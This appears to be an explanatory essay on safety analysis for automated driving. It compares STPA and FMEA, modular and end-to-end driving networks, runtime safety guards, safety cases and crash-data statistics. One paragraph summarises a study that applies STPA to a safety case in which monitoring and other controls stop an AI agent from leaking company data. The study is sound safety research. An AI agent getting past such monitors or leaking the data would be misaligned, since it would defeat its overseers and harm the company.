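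A common alternative is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. An analyst listing the pump's failures would probably include "delivers too little" and "stops unexpectedly". An authorised pause is expected and isn't a fault, so it could easily be missing from the list. An experienced analyst might still think of it, since nothing in the method rules out looking beyond failures.

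STPA could also reveal the danger from two sedatives if the analysts included both pumps in the diagram, because it would show them acting on one patient with no communication between them. If the analysts drew only the dosing assistant and its own pump, they could complete all four steps without finding the hazard. STPA doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, so the hospital would need other evidence to decide which ones to deal with first.

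### How STPA compares with component-based analysis

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the causes that FMEA and other traditional methods found, as well as many more, often involving software or interactions in which no component failed. Leveson created STPA, so independent comparisons matter more, and their results are mixed.

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published a controlled experiment in 2015 in which 21 students analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, but inexperienced analysts needed more time to use it. Results from students on small exercises are weak evidence of how professional teams would perform, although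 a hospital's first analysts might be equally new to STPA.

Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both FMEA and STPA to a car's forward-collision avoidance system and got broadly similar results. This is only one case, but it suggests that careful analysts can find many of the same hazards with either method. Finding more hazards would not prove a method better, because a long list may contain many trivial or overlapping scenarios. It would be more useful to test whether a method finds serious hazards that later cause trouble in operation, but that evidence is much harder to collect.

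Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to advanced AI systems. In 2025 Simon Mylius used it to examine a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. According to the outline, monitoring and other controls would stop the agent from leaking sensitive data. Mylius listed the unsafe commands in that arrangement and worked out how some of them might arise. He concluded that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside tests of what models can do. His comparison with unstructured analysis doesn't show whether STPA would find more than a careful FMEA of the same agent and its monitors.

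## Modular and end-to-end systems in automated driving

If separate modules can interact in dangerous ways, developers could instead train a single end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands or into a path for the car to follow. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle along roads in 1989 using a coarse camera image and a laser range finder. Today Tesla and the British company Wayve are building cars around end-to-end networks, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues that such a network isn't safe enough without other protections.

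### A pedestrian behind a van

In this hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (about 27 miles per hour) past a row of parked vehicles. A pedestrian is about to cross from behind a van, which hides all but her head and one shoulder from the car's camera.

In a modular system, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path and speed. Suppose the perception module calculates a 40% chance that a shape beside a van is a person, but passes on only objects that score above 50%. The planning module never receives the 40% estimate, which would have been a good reason to slow down, so it treats the lane as empty and keeps the car's speed. If the shape is a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7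 metres per second squared, it will hit her at about 7 metres per second. From a speed of 8 metres per second, it could have stopped in 7 metres.

If the score is 60%, the planner receives the pedestrian's position and speed, and perhaps an estimate that she is 70% likely to wait. Engineers can check each of these values against a recording. But Kapse notes that perception modules typically pass on only a box around each object and a label, so the planner doesn't receive the information that she is looking at her phone.

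*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which a perception module would report similar free space. On a highway with a queue in the right lane, the car can reasonably use that space. On a street where a school bus is waiting and lessons have just finished, the car should drive more slowly because children may run out between parked vehicles. Whether it is a school holiday could also matter.

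An end-to-end network has no fixed threshold between perception and planning. It can learn to slow down for the combination of a pedestrian's shoulder, a school bus and a row of vans, although nobody has defined that combination as a danger. But training doesn't guarantee that the network will keep the information it needs to do this. If the car fails to slow down, engineers can't tell from the car's path alone whether the network missed the pedestrian or predicted that she would probably wait.

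The modular system can also keep this information. Its designers could pass weak detections to the planner and mark the area behind the van as hidden, so that the planner slows the car even when the perception module has found nobody. But they would have to think of each useful clue, whereas the developers of an end-to-end system need enough examples in which the clue matters.

### Joint training with readable outputs

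UniAD, a 2023 research system, was an attempt to combine the benefits of modular and end-to-end designs. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes it as a chain of learned modules that track other road users, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas will be occupied. A learned planner then proposes a path, and a final step moves that path away from the areas predicted to be occupied. Developers train the modules together, so an error in the planned path can also change the perception modules.

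In the example with the van, engineers could display a box around the pedestrian and show her predicted movements. But UniAD's planner works from the modules' internal features, which are long lists of numbers, not from what is displayed. These features may preserve weak evidence that a threshold would have removed, but, as with concept leakage, the display may not explain what the planner does. In one of Look's simulations, UniAD detected a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its planner drove into it after four seconds.

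Later research systems changed parts of this design. DiffusionDrive (2025), for example, generates paths by diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a usable output. In industry, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned features and can be trained end to end. The model also produces readable descriptions of objects and a readable map of the road, which Waymo uses to check the car's path, run simulations and evaluate its driving.

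Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super produces a written reasoning trace along with each path. Nvidia says the trace helps engineers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. A sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian behind the van" is easier to understand than a map of occupied areas. But engineers would have to test the explanation by rerunning the scene, as with the dosing model's written reasons.

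### Replacing only the planner

Because UniAD's intermediate outputs are readable, Look could replace its learned planner while leaving its perception unchanged. He built 16 conventional planners by combining four ways of finding a route with four ways of choosing the car's movement along it. All of them used UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, without a detailed map, and produced the same kind of output, six points for the car to follow. Any difference in driving therefore came from the planner.

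He tested them on 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and adds other cars. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best conventional planner scored 41.8. Nine of the 16 conventional planners scored higher than UniAD's and seven scored lower, but the difference was greater than two standard errors for only six of the nine and two of the seven.

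| Cars added to the scene | UniAD's planner | Best conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Stationary | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Travelling in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering towards the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best conventional planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't separate planning errors from perception errors. The conventional planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't predict that they would turn.

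The result is good evidence against assuming that a learned planner is better than a conventional one. But it covers only one end-to-end model, and WA-JEPA, a newer learned system, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator added no pedestrians, and its score doesn't penalise a car for using the oncoming lane.

Planners also differ in performance when they receive perfect information about other road users. Look reports published scores from nuPlan, a simulated benchmark that provides this information and in which other traffic reacts to the car. On the standard set, PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.1, while a learned planner based on diffusion scored 82.8. Adding rules to refine the learned planner's paths raised its score to 92.9. On a harder set, PDM-Closed scored 75.2, the learned planner scored 69.2, and the learned planner with added rules scored 82.0.

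Scores on the harder set probably underestimate PDM-Closed, because researchers built the set from scenarios in which this planner performed poorly. *RAD-LAD* (2026) likewise warns that benchmarks of rare situations partly reflect PDM-Closed's design limits. None of the nuPlan scores account for the problem of the van, because the benchmark gives every planner the positions of the other road users.

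### A safety system that can override the learned driver

Developers can also leave the learned driver as it is and add runtime assurance to check each path it proposes. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of SafetyNet, whose rule-based layer can change a path that the car couldn't physically follow, that breaks a traffic rule, or that is likely to lead to a collision.

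NVIDIA shows a similar arrangement in a diagram of its Halos safety system. An end-to-end model runs beside a modular system with its own perception, prediction and planning. Safety checks then determine whether the car follows the end-to-end model's plan or a fallback plan. In the example with the van, the end-to-end model might miss the pedestrian and plan to keep driving at 12 metres per second. The modular system could reject that plan only if its own perception module had found her or marked the area behind the van as hidden.

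Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, describes a version with three parts. A "primary" system makes a prediction, such as where the lane is, and a "guardian" checks it. If the guardian rejects the prediction, the car uses a separate prediction from a "fallback". Suppose each part is wrong with probability ε, and their errors are independent. The whole arrangement fails if the primary and guardian are both wrong, or if the fallback is wrong when exactly one of the other two is wrong:

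P(failure) = ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) ≈ 3ε²

If ε is one in 1,000, the chance of failure is about three in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state a general theorem of this kind in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, and explicitly assume independence in their slides. But if the guardian misses 10% of the primary's errors, perhaps because the same van blocks both views, the chance of failure rises to about one in 10,000, which is more than 30 times higher.

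A safety system's independence depends on where it gets its information. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) proposes a guard that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, without retraining the driving model. The guard is easy to add because it works with any end-to-end model that exposes its information about the scene. But if the model misses a pedestrian, the guard may not identify the resulting command as unsafe.

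Waymo calls its validation layer separate and independent, but its 2025 post describes one part of the main model producing both the car's path and signals for validating that path. Neither that post nor Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports how often the layer catches a dangerous path, or how often it misses one because of an error it shares with the main model. The layer also uses AI, so engineers can't assure it as easily as a short list of fixed rules.

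### What companies have shown and what they assert

Waymo's main evidence comes from public roads. In the 2025 post, the company reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, after well over 100 million driverless miles. By August 2026 it had driven more than 200 million. These figures are Waymo's own and cover the whole service, including its sensors, maps and operating rules.

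Waymo prefers a few large models to many specialised ones, which it says become impossible to maintain at scale. It also opposes a "single, black box". Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Neither the article nor Waymo's post gives test results for those systems. Axios also points out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour a company with its long record of driving.

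Mobileye favours separate components for sensing, planning and acting. Its post *Compound AI* (2025) argues that engineers should write some safety rules themselves instead of having a network learn them, but it contains no safety data. Mobileye's slides present theorems about simplified systems, which show what would follow from their assumptions but not how its cars drive. The company doesn't reject end-to-end networks completely, and the slides include one that produces control commands directly, as a redundant component that doesn't have to be very reliable.

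Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, has certified the development processes behind Halos. The certification is evidence about how Nvidia develops the system, but it doesn't establish how often the safety checks would prevent a crash. Turing Post reports that Ali Kani of Nvidia describes the software as a dual-stack architecture, with a conventional safety system beside the learned driver.

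Wayve's AV2.0 uses a single network for the whole driving task, and a Wayve employee co-wrote a study of how to argue that such a vehicle is safe. Axios describes Tesla as betting on an end-to-end system that uses only cameras. In its slides, Mobileye cites public data on version 12.5 of Tesla's driving software to argue that collecting more data brings only gradual progress. This is a competitor's interpretation of data from an old version, so it is weak evidence about Tesla's current system.

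### Separate tests and accumulated errors

Ullrich and colleagues explain that in driving, too, fixed interfaces let engineers assure and replace modules separately. Mobileye uses this approach to measure the failure rate of perception separately from that of driving decisions. It can test perception on recordings from billions of miles driven by customers, without putting an automated car on the road. If developers retrain an end-to-end network, however, they have to test the whole driving task again.

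However, Ullrich and colleagues also argue that testing modules separately becomes insufficient as they become more dependent on each other. A pedestrian's behaviour depends partly on whether the car slows down, so the prediction module needs the car's plan as an input. Suppose the planner proposes keeping the car's speed, the prediction module therefore predicts that the pedestrian will wait, and the planner keeps the speed because of that prediction. Every value passed between the modules is valid, and each calculation may be reasonable on its own, but the car is now relying on the pedestrian to get out of its way.

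Another objection to modular systems is that errors accumulate from one module to the next. Kapse gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a dangerous path. Joint training can help later parts compensate for such mistakes, but a modular planner can also compensate, for example by leaving enough space to allow for an error in a pedestrian's position. An end-to-end network also makes errors in its internal calculations, even though engineers can't assign each stage its own error rate.

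Mobileye argues in its slides that training a whole system together can make it less reliable. In its example, three sensors each answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with a small probability ε. Two are easy to interpret, but the third gives the right answer only after a more complicated calculation. If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error rate falls to roughly ε². A single network that receives all the data quickly learns to use the easy sensors, but its error rate then stays at ε for a long time, because it is nearly always right and few examples remain that would teach it to use the third sensor.

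Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz calculate that with ε at one in 1,000, this delay would last about 1,000 times as long as training the difficult sensor's network alone. The theorem shows a real way that joint training can fail, but it concerns an artificial example with independent errors. Developers can also avoid the problem by training each sensor's network separately before training them together.

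### Rare events

An end-to-end network that learns by imitation chooses the path a human driver would probably take. If 80% of drivers pass a parked van without slowing down, the network will do the same, even if the other 20% are right to slow down. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe this as a preference for what is common and incorrect over what is rare and correct, and give the example that most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely.

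As well as training a network by imitation, developers can reward it for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules, and they can simulate events that seldom happen on real roads. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can generate camera and lidar data for a car facing a vehicle travelling the wrong way. A similar simulator could generate thousands of cases in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. These would be useful only if the pedestrians moved and looked realistic, and someone would still have to choose which dangers to include.

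Modular systems have trouble with rare events too, because their rules cover only what engineers anticipated. The Uber crash, which involved a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, is an example. A large learned model may recognise a danger that no rule covers. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A module that reported only free space would allow the car to continue, but Waymo's vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text, can recommend another route.

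These arguments support using learned models to interpret unusual scenes and fixed rules to prevent dangers that engineers can define. A car following a rule such as "drive slowly enough to stop before a hidden area" wouldn't need to recognise the pedestrian. But it would have to identify which areas were hidden, and applying the rule to every parked vehicle could make it unacceptably slow.

### A safety case for an end-to-end vehicle

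An end-to-end system has no separate perception or planning module, so engineers cannot make a safety claim about either one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth et al., 2025) therefore divides the safety argument for Wayve's AV2.0 by stage of development. It begins with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces it with the more specific claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. The argument must also support a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct.

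The argument has three parts, which cover setting the requirements, testing the vehicle and monitoring it on the road. Together they contain 15 stages, such as planning tests or handling incidents. At each stage, engineers must consider five factors (people, tools, methods, materials and the surrounding organisation) and show how they have measured the quality of each. This gives ten smaller arguments per stage, or at least 150 in total.

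For the pedestrian behind the van, the developers could write a requirement about people emerging from hidden areas, check that the training data includes such scenes, test the complete car and monitor near misses after release. They wouldn't need to claim that an internal module detects her shoulder, which would assume a separation that the network doesn't have. But if the car failed the test, the safety case would do little to help engineers find out why.

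Chen and colleagues work through only parts of the case. For example, they use a test manager's CV as evidence that a suitable person is in charge, and a further check to confirm the manager's qualifications. They report no crash rates or driving-test results, and they acknowledge that their mostly qualitative measures aren't sufficient for complex evidence. The study shows how to organise an argument about an end-to-end vehicle, but not whether AV2.0 is safe.

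Their framework also can't guarantee complete coverage, though they present that as one of its benefits. A company could provide evidence for every stage of development and still forget to write a requirement about hidden pedestrians. Dividing a vehicle into modules doesn't prevent that omission either.

It should be possible to argue that an end-to-end vehicle is safe from its overall performance, since driving safely is a property of the whole car, but enough relevant evidence is hard to obtain. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most public evidence for end-to-end driving is benchmark results rather than safety certificates that could support use on the road. It recommends adding systems that monitor or limit the learned planner, which would give the safety case another source of evidence.

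Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), who lead Mobileye, argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a car must crash no more often than human drivers and also avoid unreasonable risks. An average crash rate would not be enough to show this, because a car might have fewer crashes overall but hit more people who step out from behind vans. Developers would need results for that situation as well as for all their driving combined.

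### What crash data can show about architecture

Existing crash records can't isolate the effect of architecture. Waymo combines cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, and operates without a driver in the cities it serves, while Tesla relies on cameras. If their crash rates differed, the cause could be the sensors, the maps, the roads or the learned system. Thirumalai reports that the car's view of its surroundings was much better when Waymo trained its models with all three types of sensor, so a comparison that ignored sensors would be misleading.

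The crash rate of a supervised car also depends on its driver, who may take control and prevent a crash that the software would have caused. The car could therefore have a good record even with poor software. Statistical adjustments can help account for known differences, such as miles driven at night, but they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of sensors if every car with one architecture also has different sensors from those with the other.

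A better comparison would install both architectures in identical cars, use the same maps and randomly assign trips in the same cities. Suppose one system has one serious crash per million miles and the other has 0.8. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of miles each system must drive, in millions, is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353

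Each system would therefore need about 350 million miles, and its developers couldn't make major changes during the test. Waymo's entire record is a little over 200 million miles, and it has repeatedly retrained its models over that distance. A simulator allows much faster controlled comparisons, as in Look's experiment, but one that adds no pedestrians can't show which car would slow down for the person behind the van.
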